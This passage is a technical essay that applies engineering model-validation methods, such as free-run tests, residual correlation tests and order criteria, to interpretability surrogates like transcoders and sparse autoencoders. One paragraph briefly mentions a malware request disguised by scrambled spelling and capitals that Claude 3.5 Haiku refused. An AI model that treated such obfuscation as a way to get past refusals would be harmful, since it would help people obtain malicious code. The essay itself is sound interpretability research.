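One-step prediction can make a poor model look good. If the measurements come in quick succession, the output hardly changes between them, so a model that just repeats the last measurement will do well. Schoukens and Ljung fitted two linear models to their electronic circuit, which imitates a mass on a stiffening spring. The two models had nearly equal simulation errors, but one was much better at one-step prediction because it described in more detail how its own errors develop over time. This helped it correct its predictions but did not make it a better model of the circuit.

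*Online system identification in a Duffing oscillator by free energy minimisation* (2020) reports errors for three models of an oscillator of the same type, one linear and two nonlinear. Their mean squared one-step errors were about 0.00006 and within 2 per cent of one another. In free-run simulation the errors were 16 to 17 times larger, and the gap between the best model and the linear one widened to 8 per cent.

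MathWorks recommends fitting models by their one-step prediction errors but usually validating them by simulation. A compromise is to predict k steps ahead, choosing k to match the intended use. A controller that gets a fresh measurement at every step may never need a long simulation. Schoukens and Ljung advise against building a complicated simulation model when a simple prediction model is enough.

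### Layers as steps

In a feedforward network, the order of the layers can stand in for time, because each layer works on what the earlier ones produced. A researcher who has trained a transcoder for every MLP can therefore run both kinds of test. In the one-step test, each transcoder receives the activations that the original network computed, and the researcher compares its output with the real MLP's output. In the free run, the transcoders replace the MLPs, so each one's input depends on the earlier transcoders' outputs.

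The free run is harder, as in engineering, because errors in one step carry into the next. Suppose that on some input the first layer outputs 1.0 and its transcoder outputs 0.9. The second layer computes ReLU(10·(x − 0.95)), and its transcoder reproduces this function exactly. The one-step errors are 0.1 and 0. In the free run, the second transcoder receives 0.9 and outputs 0, whereas the original layer outputs 0.5. Real transcoders are also trained on activations from the original network, so the slightly wrong activations of a free run differ from their training inputs, which can add further error.

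Researchers can instead train the substitutes end to end, to preserve the network's final output after the replacement. The substitutes' scores may then depend on whether they are tested in the same way they were trained. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model into simple parts and compared this method with transcoders. They found their decomposition more robust than end-to-end methods when the evaluation protocol differed from the training protocol. A score for a set of transcoders is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs they received in training and in the test.

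### Anthropic's replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, built a replacement model for an 18-layer language model. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The construction goes as follows:

1. Run the original network on a large amount of text, and record the stream at each layer and the output of each MLP. The largest transcoder for this network had 10 million features and trained on about 3 billion tokens.
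2. Train the features to predict the MLP outputs. With x(k) for the stream at layer k, the features' activations are a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k)·x(k)), where the matrix E(k) holds the directions that the features read, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The prediction for the MLP at layer k is the sum of what the features of layers 1 to k write there. Training minimizes the squared error over all layers plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.
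3. Run the network on a new prompt with the attention layers working as usual. At each layer, calculate the features from the current stream and use their prediction in place of the MLP's output.
4. Compare the most likely next token with the original network's.

With the largest transcoder, the two agreed on 50 per cent of prompts. Agreement increased with the number of features. Cross-layer transcoders did better than separate transcoders for each layer, and both did better than the network's own neurons with the weaker activations set to zero.

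Ameisen and colleagues drew the prompts, which were short passages, at random from the Pile, a public text collection, excluding its books. They kept only cases where the original network predicted the next token correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. They wanted to remove "boring" tokens, such as the end of a half-finished word. Removing them makes the test harder, since a small error rarely changes the top token when the network is nearly certain. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) replaced only a network's final step, the conversion into logits, with a sparse reconstruction, and found that the top token stayed the same more often when its lead over the runner-up was large. Requiring a correct prediction probably makes the test easier, because it removes cases where the network was guessing. Barez and colleagues repeat the 50 per cent figure as a result on prompts from the Pile without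 mentioning the selection, which makes it sound like an estimate for ordinary text.

Fifty per cent is far above chance for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, but the replacement model keeps the original attention layers, which help produce its predictions. A natural baseline, like the constant in the engineers' fit formula, would be the same network with every MLP output held at its average.

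### The local version matches by construction

Since half the prompts came out wrong, Ameisen and colleagues do not use the free-running model to study a particular answer. They build a local replacement model for one prompt. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, who apply the method to an image generator, set out the substitutions in full:

- Each attention layer keeps the attention weights that the original network computed on this input.
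- Each normalization step, which rescales the stream, keeps the denominator from the original run.
- Each MLP becomes its transcoder plus an error term, a stored constant equal to the transcoder's error on this input.

If y is the real output of an MLP and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction, the substitute returns

ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

Every layer then passes on exactly what the original layer did, and the final logits are identical.

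The error terms make the match exact for any ŷ, even if the transcoder has random weights or always outputs zero. In the latter case, the error terms supply the entire MLP output. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features describe the network. An engineer could likewise get a fit of 100 by running a simulation and adding the recorded errors back in. Ameisen and colleagues say that the match doesn't guarantee that the local model and the network use the same mechanism. They use the local model to generate hypotheses, which they then check by perturbing the real network.

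Two local models can reproduce a network's output equally well but explain very different amounts of it. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared two local models that both reproduced the output exactly. They measured the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms, which have no explanation. The share was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

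The error terms also make it hard to compare published agreement figures. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that a replacement for Qwen-3 0.6B, a small open model, agrees with the original on the top token 98.7 per cent of the time. They traced the model's circuits with a local model that freezes attention and normalization. Their figure is comparable with Anthropic's 50 per cent only if it comes from a free run, without error terms, on prompts of similar difficulty. Despite the high agreement, two of the three memory operations they traced in the 0.6B model had circuits with no detectable effect on the answer.

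### When a worse reconstruction gives a better output

Researchers usually train transcoders on reconstruction error, a one-step measure, but want them to preserve the behaviour of the whole network. These goals can conflict. Suppose a layer writes two independent numbers, a with variance 1 and b with variance 9, and later layers read only a. If a surrogate reproduces b exactly but replaces a with its average, it misses 10 per cent of the layer's variance and loses all the information that later layers use. Reproducing a exactly and replacing b with its average would miss 90 per cent of the variance but leave the network's output unchanged.

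Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a reversal of this kind in real language models. They compared transcoders with pruned MLPs, which keep only the 32, 64 or 128 most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. The reconstruction score was the share of the MLP output's variance that the substitute missed. The output score was the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the model with the substitute and those of the original model.

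Without adjustment, the pruned neurons did worse than the transcoders on both scores. On Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, their reconstruction was less accurate than a constant would have been. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct each layer's pruned output. With this correction, the neurons beat the transcoders on KL divergence but still had a substantially higher reconstruction error. This pattern held across models from three families. Adding a direct path from the layer's input to its output improved the reconstruction but not the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

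The comparison slightly favored the linear map, because it was trained partly on the KL divergence itself. Giving the transcoders the same kind of correction would be a fairer test of whether neurons are the better units. But the result shows that a surrogate with a larger reconstruction error can still be the better replacement, so the one-step score cannot replace a free-run test.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the real MLP. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 when one Jacobian is a positive multiple of the other and near 0 when they are unrelated. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was only about 0.3.

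Nearly all of this alignment came from what they call neuron features, which are transcoder features that read from and write to almost the same directions as a single neuron of the original MLP. Neuron features alone reached the same 0.3, and all other features together reached about 0.05. Two-thirds of the way through the network, neuron features made up more than half of all feature activations in most of the transcoders they examined.

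Poor slopes may help explain why free runs go wrong. In a free run, a layer's input is the original input plus a small error, and the slopes determine how the layer responds to that error. A transcoder can predict the right output on every recorded input and still respond to the error quite differently from the real MLP.

Finally, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted how many features of one had a close match in the other:

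| Features in the transcoder | Features with a match | Matched features that are neuron features | Share of activations from matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of repeatable features. In this type of transcoder, many of the other features stayed close to their random starting directions throughout training, which would explain why a second run did not find them. The result depends on the training method, though. In another type of transcoder, most of the features that ever became active moved well away from their starting directions, and a substantial number of repeatable features were not neuron features.

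### What counts as a match

Top-token agreement is a coarse score because it ignores differences in probability that leave the top token unchanged, which the KL divergence counts. Suppose the toy network's only answers are "yes" and "no", and f is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The proxy 2·x1 always has the same sign as f, so it always gives the same answer and agreement is 100 per cent, despite the missing fifth of the variance. But on the input (1, −1) the network's value is 1, which gives "yes" a probability of 73 per cent, while the proxy's value is 2, which gives 88 per cent.

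Agreement can also understate how close the surrogate is to the network. If the network gives two leading tokens probabilities of 31 and 30 per cent and the surrogate gives them 30 and 31, the top token changes although the probabilities barely differ. It therefore helps to report both scores, along with the gap between the network's top two probabilities on the test prompts.

Circuit researchers often use a normalized faithfulness score. In the form that Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give, it is

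score = (circuit − baseline) / (network − baseline)

Each term is a measure of performance, such as the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong ones. The baseline is the full network's performance on a corrupted prompt that lacks the information needed to answer. A perfect circuit scores 1, but other circuits can score below 0 or above 1.

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) used this kind of score to evaluate circuits in the small language model Pythia-70m. They studied sentences that invite a wrong first reading, such as "After the politician signed the bill", where the next word may be "was", and looked for the sparse autoencoder features that made the model favour one reading over the other. A circuit of 65 features for this type of sentence scored 3.48. A circuit of 155 features for another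 type, such as "The guitarist knew the song", scored 0.20.

Like the scores above 100 per cent for the indirect object circuit, the 3.48 means that the circuit overshoots, presumably because it leaves out features that weaken the preference. Hanna and Mueller say that values far from 1 indicate missing features, and that getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features. They therefore do not claim to have found the whole mechanism, and base their conclusions on what the most influential features respond to.

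Wu and Barez found similar values on ordinary multiple-choice questions, including 2.15 and −1.57. They propose a score that treats overshooting and undershooting alike:

new score = 1 − |network − circuit| / |network − baseline|, or 0 if this is negative

The new score always lies between 0 and 1, but it still divides by the gap between the network and the baseline, which can be tiny. On the question that scored 2.15, the network's performance was −0.04, the baseline's −0.16 and the circuit's 0.10. On the question that scored −1.57, the same three values were 0.96, 0.53 and −0.13. The first circuit differs from the network by 0.14 and the second by 1.09, yet both get a new score of 0. Publishing the three raw numbers would avoid the problem.

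Using this score, Wu and Barez report that circuits containing 1.3 per cent of a model's connections recover about 60 per cent of its performance on an average multiple-choice question. They search for a separate circuit for each question and keep the best of several candidates. The 60 per cent therefore measures how well a circuit can fit one question and doesn't show how well it would do on new ones.

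### New samples and new distributions

Testing a surrogate on a randomly held-out part of the dataset shows whether it has learned more than the quirks of its training sample. But the held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data, so testing the surrogate on a different kind of input requires data from a different distribution.

Schoukens and Ljung give an example where only a test on data unlike the fitting data distinguished between models. They simplified a nonlinear model of their spring circuit in stages, from four nonlinear branches to one. On new data similar to the fitting data, the error stayed at 0.40 per cent, so this test gave no reason beyond simplicity to prefer the single-branch model. On a signal with twice the amplitude, the error fell considerably as they removed branches. The single-branch model also had the same structure as the physical circuit.

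Friedman and colleagues ran this sort of test on neural networks in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small transformers on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code, then simplified the networks' internal representations by reducing their dimensions or grouping them into clusters. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar data than on data with new kinds of structure. In some cases the original network handled the new structures correctly but the simplified version didn't, so someone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated the network.

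Ameisen and colleagues accept that the same could happen to their transcoders, and that even a transcoder with zero error on its training distribution might have learned a different function and fail elsewhere. They hope that broad training data and the need to match every layer reduce the risk. In one of their examples, the network, Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused a request for malware disguised by scrambled spelling and capitals. On the scrambled words, the local replacement model consisted almost entirely of error terms, and they could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a single prompt, but safety researchers are often interested in such unusual inputs.

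Surrogates that imitate a network are easy to test on a new distribution, because the researcher can run the network on the new inputs to get the right answers. A probe predicts a property of the text, so someone has to label the new inputs before the probe can be tested on them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments show that a probe's high score can be misleading. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they searched for a single neuron and a single transcoder feature that could detect it. They scored these units by AUC, the chance that a random example with the phrase gets a higher value than a random example without it. The neurons averaged 0.988, which looks nearly perfect. But in the web text that activated each chosen unit most strongly, the transcoder features responded to the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the neurons in almost none.

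A likely reason is that a given phrase is common in the probe's test set but very rare in ordinary text. Suppose a detector responds to every occurrence of a phrase and to 1 per cent of everything else. About 99 per cent of its responses are correct if half the examples contain the phrase, but only about 1 per cent are if one example in 10,000 does. The high AUC also hid differences between transcoders. On the open model Qwen 3 4B, two types of transcoder had the same AUC, but the chosen feature's strongest activation occurred on text containing the right phrase in 2.6 per cent of cases for one type and 21.7 per cent for the other.

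## Examining what the surrogate leaves unexplained

A score on new data measures how large a surrogate's errors are, but not whether they are random or follow a pattern. A pattern usually means that a better model could have captured more. Engineers therefore use two standard tests to look for patterns in the residuals, which in practice are the one-step prediction errors on validation data.

### Whiteness and independence

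The whiteness test checks whether the residual is related to its own past. For N residuals with an average of zero, the autocovariance at lag τ is

r_ε(τ) = (1/N) · Σ ε(t)·ε(t−τ)

where the sum runs over all times t. Dividing by r_ε(0), the variance of the residual, gives the autocorrelation, which lies between −1 and 1. Engineers call a sequence white if its autocorrelation is zero at every lag except 0. The independence test makes the same calculation with past inputs:

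r_εu(τ) = (1/N) · Σ ε(t)·u(t−τ)

According to MathWorks' *What Is Residual Analysis?*, a peak at lag k means the model does not properly describe how the input u(t−k) affects the output y(t).

Suppose the true plant is y(t) = 0.5·u(t−1) + 0.25·u(t−2) + e(t) and the model leaves out the second term, so the residual is 0.25·u(t−2) + e(t). If the input and the disturbance are both white, so is the residual, and the model passes the whiteness test. But the residual is correlated with the input at lag 2, and the engineer can tell from the lag which term to add. The correlation is 0.71 if u has a variance of 1 and e a variance of 0.0625. A model with both terms can instead fail only the whiteness test. For example, if e is a slow draught over the water tank, the residuals are correlated with their own past but not with the heater's voltage.

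Correlations in a finite sample are never exactly zero, so engineers compare them with a bound. At a single lag, chance produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, and 99 per cent of them fall within 2.58 standard deviations of zero. Pelckmans also gives a joint form of each test, which covers m lags at once:

whiteness: N · ( r_ε(1)² + … + r_ε(m)² ) / r_ε(0)²

independence: N · rᵀ · ( r_ε(0)·R )⁻¹ · r

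Here r is the list of the m values of r_εu, and R is the m-by-m table of average products of past inputs. For a white input, the independence formula reduces to N times the sum of the squared correlations. If the model is good, both statistics approximately follow the chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of m squared standard normal variables. With ten lags, a good model gives a value above 23.2 only about 1 per cent of the time.

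The joint test can detect a pattern too weak to show at any one lag. With N = 1,000, the single-lag bound is 0.082, so ten autocorrelations of 0.05 would all pass. But their joint statistic is 1,000 × 10 × 0.0025 = 25, which fails the joint test.

Pelckmans also tests residuals by counting their sign changes, which needs almost no calculation. White residuals change sign about every second step, so 1,000 of them should have about 500 sign changes, give or take 16. If there are only 440, the errors come in runs of the same sign.

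*A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) points out that models with too many parameters often pass these tests. A model can also pass and still be inaccurate in free run, because the residuals come from one-step predictions.

### What a lag means in a network

Whiteness matters less when the engineer only wants to know how the input affects the output. Output-error models describe that effect without modeling the disturbance, and MathWorks advises their users to focus on whether the residuals are independent of the input. If the residuals are correlated with the input, Schoukens and Ljung recommend trying a more flexible linear part, which may remove the correlation with little effort. If the residuals are correlated only with their own past, they recommend adding a noise model, which will improve the predictions.

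A feedforward network has no time dimension, so a researcher has to choose something to take the place of time. The order of the prompts is a poor choice because, with independently drawn prompts, the error on one carries no information about the error on the next, so even a useless surrogate passes the whiteness test.

Token position is a better choice of lag. If a sparse autoencoder has no feature for legal language, its errors at neighbouring positions in a contract will probably be similar. The researcher can also use layers as lags and check whether activity at layer 19 predicts the error at layer 20.

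One can also sort the inputs by some quantity and treat the sorted order as time. Eshbaugh's flat linear proxy for x·sin(x) would fail such a test, because neighbouring values of x have nearly the same error.

According to MathWorks, correlations between the residuals and later inputs do not necessarily count against the fitted model, because they may come from feedback, where the output influences the next input. A language model has this kind of feedback when it reads its own earlier output.

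### The part of the residual that the input causes

Ljung describes independence in terms of cause and effect. He splits the residual into the model's error, which the input causes, and the disturbance, which would have been the same if the input had been different.

The disturbance does not have to be random in this account. In one of Ljung's examples, an earthquake record disturbs the system. Ground motion lasts for many samples, so even a perfect model of the path from input to output would leave residuals far from white. But the earthquake would have been the same whatever the input, so those residuals should have no systematic relation to the input.

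To estimate the part caused by the input, Ljung fits a second model, the model error model, with the input as its input and the residual as its output. A simple version is

ε(t) = c1·u(t−1) + c2·u(t−2) + … + cm·u(t−m) + w(t)

where w(t) is what remains. For the model that left out 0.25·u(t−2), the fit would give a c2 of about 0.25 and values near zero for the other coefficients. If zero is a plausible value for every coefficient, the engineer has found no evidence against the original model. If not, the error model gives the size of the error and the conditions under which it occurs, which may show that the original is still good enough for some purposes.

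### A bound that widens with the error

To decide whether a correlation is larger than chance would produce, an engineer has to know how much noise there is. The standard test estimates the noise from the residuals of the model under test. *Validity of the Standard Cross-Correlation Test for Model Structure Validation* (Douma, Bombois and Van den Hof, 2005) showed that the test is therefore valid only if the model has no structural error, which is the assumption the test is supposed to check. Engineers at the time relied on this test almost exclusively.

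For a white input with variance s², the 99 per cent bound on r_εu(τ) is

2.58 · √( s² · r_ε(0) / N )

The residual variance r_ε(0) includes the model's errors, so a worse model gets a wider bound. For example, if N is 256, s² is 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.09, the bound should be 0.048. If the model's errors add 0.27 to the residual variance, the bound doubles to 0.097. A value of 0.07 then passes, although it is well above what the noise could plausibly produce.

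In their simulation, Douma and colleagues used the same N, input variance and noise variance with a fourth-order plant. A second-order model passed the standard test even though it was badly wrong. Its 99 per cent uncertainty range, calculated as if noise were the only source of error, did not contain the true plant. They then fitted models of every order from 1 to 10 and applied the joint test. With the noise estimated from each model's own residuals, all ten passed. With the true noise level, the lowest-order model to pass was the fourth-order one, which matches the plant's order.

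The standard test still works well in many practical cases. The bound reflects the average size of the model's errors over all lags, but the correlations these errors cause are often concentrated in the first few lags, where they can exceed the bound.

Douma and colleagues recommend estimating the noise another way. The engineer can apply the same input twice and subtract one output from the other, which cancels everything the input caused and leaves only noise. If the input can't be repeated, the engineer can fit a second model of very high order, which has little structural error, and estimate the noise from its residuals. In the simulation, this second method also picked the correct order. A model error model uses the data more efficiently than separate correlations, but it too depends on a good estimate of the noise.

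### Networks have no noise, but surrogates miss context

A trained network has no noise, so the repeated-input method would give a noise level of zero, and any residual of a surrogate that receives the full input is model error. The tests are still useful for finding which inputs the surrogate handles badly. However, the researcher tests only a sample of inputs, so a correlation in the sample may be due to chance and may not hold over the whole distribution.

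Many surrogates receive only part of the network's input. A linear proxy, for example, might predict a network's rating of a film review using only the number of words of praise. Everything else in the review acts on the residual like a disturbance. In an experiment on a plant, the engineer can choose the input at random, which makes it independent of the disturbance. But words in a text are not independent of one another, and a review with more words of praise probably also has more exclamation marks.

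For example, suppose a network computes f = x1 + x2, where each input is +1 or −1 and x2 equals x1 nine times out of ten. The best linear surrogate that uses only x1 is 1.8·x1, because its coefficient includes most of the effect of x2. The residual, x2 − 0.8·x1, has no correlation with x1, so the surrogate passes the independence test. But changing x1 from −1 to +1 while holding x2 fixed raises the output by 2, whereas the surrogate predicts a rise of 3.6. By Ljung's definition, x1 causes part of this residual, and testing for correlation with x1 cannot detect it.

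The zero correlation is guaranteed, because least-squares residuals are always uncorrelated, on the fitting data, with every input in the linear fit. The residual is informative only when the researcher compares it with something that was not in the fit, or uses data from another distribution. Here, its correlation with x2, which the surrogate ignores, is 0.6.

### A residual that linear tests cannot see

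The toy network f = 2·x1 + x1·x2 with the surrogate 2·x1 is harder, because comparing the residual with the missing input does not help. The residual is x1·x2, and over the four equally likely inputs its correlations are:

| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The residual on the previous, independently drawn input | 0 |
| x1 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 |
| x1·x2 | 1 |

The residual passes both classical tests even though the two inputs determine it completely. Plotting it against x1 would not reveal the pattern either, because for each value of x1 the residual is +1 half of the time and −1 the other half. It is therefore statistically independent of x1, and likewise of x2. Only a test that uses both inputs together can find the pattern.

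Engineers have devised correlation tests for nonlinear models that go beyond the two classical ones. *NonSysId* (Gunawardena, Lang and He, 2024), a software package for fitting nonlinear models, includes a set that dates from 1983. The tests compare the residual with squares and products as well as with the input itself. If a plant squares its input and the inputs are symmetric about zero, the residual of the best linear model has a correlation of 0 with the input and 1 with the input's square.

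Schoukens and Ljung report that engineers often skip the more general higher-order tests because the results have too many dimensions to inspect by eye and the experiment needed for a precise estimate quickly becomes too long. For a network, the length of the experiment is a minor problem, but the number of combinations is a serious one. A vector of 1,000 activations has 499,500 pairs. If a researcher tests the product of each pair at the 99 per cent level, about 5,000 will fail by chance.

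Instead of testing the products one by one, the researcher can train a flexible model error model, such as a small neural network, to predict the residual from the input, and measure how well it does on new data. On the toy problem, it should learn the product and explain all of the residual's variance. If the model fails to predict the residual, the result is less conclusive, because the residual may contain a pattern that this model has trouble learning.

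### The errors of sparse autoencoders

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted what an engineer would call a model error model. "Dark matter" is a name for the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If x is the activation and Sae(x) the reconstruction, the residual is

error(x) = x − Sae(x)

They collected residuals from hundreds of publicly available autoencoders for three open language models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest. One regression predicted the error vector from x, and another predicted the squared length of the error.

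Predictions of the error vector explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance, depending on the autoencoder. Larger dictionaries and dictionaries with more active features had less predictable errors. Predictions of its squared length explained between 70 and 95 per cent, although the layer-by-layer results were lower in the first and last few layers. A researcher could therefore use a linear function of the activation to identify activations that the autoencoder is likely to reconstruct badly. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation vector's length, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

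Some of the predictability that Engels and colleagues call surprising comes from the set-up. An autoencoder is a fixed function of the activation x, so x completely determines the error, x − Sae(x), and a flexible enough model could predict all of it. The question is how much a linear model can predict. A linear map predicts the x term perfectly, so the regression misses only the part of Sae(x) that is not a linear function of x, with the sign reversed. If an autoencoder simply discarded half of the directions in x, a linear model could predict 100 per cent of its error.

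High predictability therefore means that the autoencoder treats some directions in much the same way on every input, for example by consistently leaving them out. The reconstructions were also about 10 per cent shorter than the activations, but this alone does not explain the predictability. If it did, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as x, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

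Engels and colleagues say the regression explains about half of the error vector. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this field, that this figure is an average over coordinates that does not account for differences in their variance. For example, if the regression explains 20 per cent of the variance in a coordinate with a variance of 9, and 80 per cent in one with a variance of 1, the average is 50 per cent, but the regression explains only 26 per cent of the total variance.

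The random split also puts tokens from the same 300 passages in both the fitting and test data. If errors within a passage are similar, the test is easier than one on new passages would be.

Engels and colleagues then compared the predictable part of the error, which they call linear error, with the remainder, which they call nonlinear error. They trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part, using the errors of one autoencoder at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts were about equal in size. The new autoencoders failed to explain 54 per cent of the variance in the linear error and 59 per cent in the nonlinear error. The features learned from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a written description of it. Both differences are modest, but they fit the idea that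 more of the linear error than of the nonlinear error consists of features the original dictionary had not yet learned.

To measure each part's effect on the network, they replaced the activation at layer 20 with the reconstruction plus one of the two parts, and recorded how much of the lost performance came back. Each part restored roughly as much as its size would suggest, though the linear error perhaps restored slightly more. So leaving out either part hurts performance, and improving only the part that a linear model can predict would leave some of the damage.

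They also treated layers as lags. The reconstructed outputs of earlier components, such as the attention layer and the MLP just before layer 20, predicted between 6 and 10 per cent of the total error at layer 20. The earlier dictionaries therefore contain some, but not most, of what the autoencoder at layer 20 misses.

What an autoencoder leaves unexplained depends partly on its training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the test on autoencoders trained only on clinical text, again for Gemma 2 9B. Their errors were smaller and harder to predict linearly than those of general-purpose autoencoders. The paper attributes this to general-purpose autoencoders dividing their capacity among many subjects and leaving out directions that matter for clinical text. The clinical autoencoders support a narrower claim, however, because their smaller errors on clinical text are not evidence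 about other text.

These residuals also matter for circuits built from autoencoder features. Such circuits often keep the errors as separate nodes, much like the error terms in a local replacement model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the circuits needed computation that the features did not explain. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

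### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

How much harm an error does depends on its direction as well as its length. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, re-examined a puzzling earlier finding that replacing activations in GPT-2 small with an autoencoder's reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities much more than replacing them with random points at the same distance from the originals. That finding suggested that the autoencoders were making systematic errors in especially damaging directions.

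Lee and Heimersheim questioned the comparison because the random points lay in all directions equally, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If later layers mostly use the directions in which activations vary, most of a random change will lie in directions that don't matter. An autoencoder's error is a piece of a real activation, so less of it lies in those directions.

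A better baseline should therefore vary in the same way as real activations. Previous work moved the original activation towards another one, but this partly erases the original, which has a large effect by itself. Lee and Heimersheim instead added the difference between two other activations, rescaled to the right length. These two were either real activations or random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They ran the comparison on about 2 million tokens.

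The autoencoders' errors no longer looked abnormal against this baseline. At layer 6, their effect on the output was nearly the same as that of the new random changes. The match varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. Engels and colleagues summarize the result by saying that the effect disappears, which is a stronger claim than the layer-by-layer evidence supports.

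The new baseline changes how the errors are interpreted, but the reconstructions alter GPT-2's predictions exactly as much as before. The errors now look like a typical displacement between activations, which is about what one would expect if the autoencoder were missing ordinary features. An error no worse than a realistic random one can still be too large for the surrogate's purpose.

Training can also move errors into less harmful directions. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end autoencoders, which are trained to preserve the network's final output. When they rescaled these autoencoders' errors at layer 6, the output changed little until the errors reached a length of about 50, then changed sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. So when a surrogate is trained to preserve the output, the length of its errors is a poor guide to their effect.

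### Significance when data are free

With 300 measurements from a plant, a correlation has to be fairly large before an engineer can tell it from chance. A researcher with a network can easily collect a million residuals, and the bound of 2.58/√N shrinks accordingly:

| Number of residuals N | Smallest correlation that fails at 99 per cent | Share of the residual's variance that it explains |
|---|---|---|
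| 100 | 0.258 | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.0258 | 0.067% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00258 | 0.00067% |

A correlation of 0.01 with the residual passes the test at N = 10,000 and fails at N = 1,000,000, though in both cases it explains one ten-thousandth of the residual's variance. Every practical surrogate of a network has some error, so almost any of them will fail a sufficiently sensitive test given enough data.

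Engineers meet the same problem when they simulate a plant without noise. Gunawardena and colleagues simulated a nonlinear model of an electric motor and used their software to recover its equation from the data. In one of their two experiments, where the input was a sum of sine waves, the residuals were not white, and their correlations with the input were partly outside the bounds. But the variance of the residuals was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸, compared with 0.058 for the output. They concluded that the model's bias was minimal, which is surely right, because an error that small has no practical consequence for anyone using the model.

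Counting tokens as independent measurements can also make the bound on the correlation too narrow. The 247,000 activations that Engels and colleagues collected came from 300 passages, and tokens in the same passage share a subject, a style and an author. If the errors in a passage are related, the effective number of measurements is smaller than the number of tokens. A researcher can get a more accurate bound by resampling whole passages and checking how much the correlation varies.

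The size of the effect is more informative than its significance. For a model error model, the researcher can report what share of the residual's variance it explains on new data, and what share of the network's output variance. In the toy network these shares are 100 and 20 per cent, so the leftover error is entirely systematic, and correcting it would let the surrogate explain another 20 per cent of the output's variance. A surrogate would gain little from a correction if its residual were fully predictable but amounted to only 0.01 per cent of the output's variance.

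The reported share also needs a clear denominator. Shi and colleagues found that researchers use "dark matter" for three quantities that cannot be converted into one another: the share of activation variance that a dictionary misses, the share of influence on the output that runs through error terms, and the share of prompts for which they got no satisfying explanation.

A component that accounts for little of the variance can still have a large effect on behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers split a network's internal vector for a concept into two parts. One part lay close to a few directions to which the network's output was sensitive, and typically carried only 6 or 7 per cent of the vector's variance. When the researchers replaced this part with the corresponding part of a second concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the network's top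 five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing the part with the remaining 93 per cent or so of the variance had this result in 5 per cent of trials.

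## Choosing how complex the surrogate may be

An engineer who finds a pattern in the residuals can often remove it by adding terms to the model. Adding a term never raises the error on the fitting data, because least squares can set the new coefficient to zero. The error on new data falls while the added terms describe the plant, then rises as further terms fit the noise in the original recording. Engineers call the size of a model its order, and they have several rules for choosing it.

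### Penalties for extra parameters

Suppose that a model with d parameters has the right form, and that the noise in N measurements has variance s². The average squared error on the fitting data is then about s²·(1 − d/N), because the parameters absorb some of the noise. On new data it is about s²·(1 + d/N), because the fitted coefficients are slightly wrong. With 10 parameters and 200 measurements, these errors are 0.95·s² and 1.05·s². The final prediction error corrects for both effects. If V is the average squared error on the fitting data,

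FPE = V · (1 + d/N) / (1 − d/N)

Dividing by 1 − d/N estimates the noise, and multiplying by 1 + d/N predicts the error on new data. Pelckmans gives two other criteria, Akaike's and a Bayesian-type one that he lists under the name minimum description length:

AIC = log V + 2d/N

MDL = V · (1 + d·log(N)/N)

The engineer calculates one of these criteria for every candidate model and chooses the model with the lowest value. Akaike's criterion and the final prediction error agree when the number of data points, N, is large, and both tend to select too high an order. The Bayesian criterion has a larger penalty per parameter and selects the right order if there are enough data.

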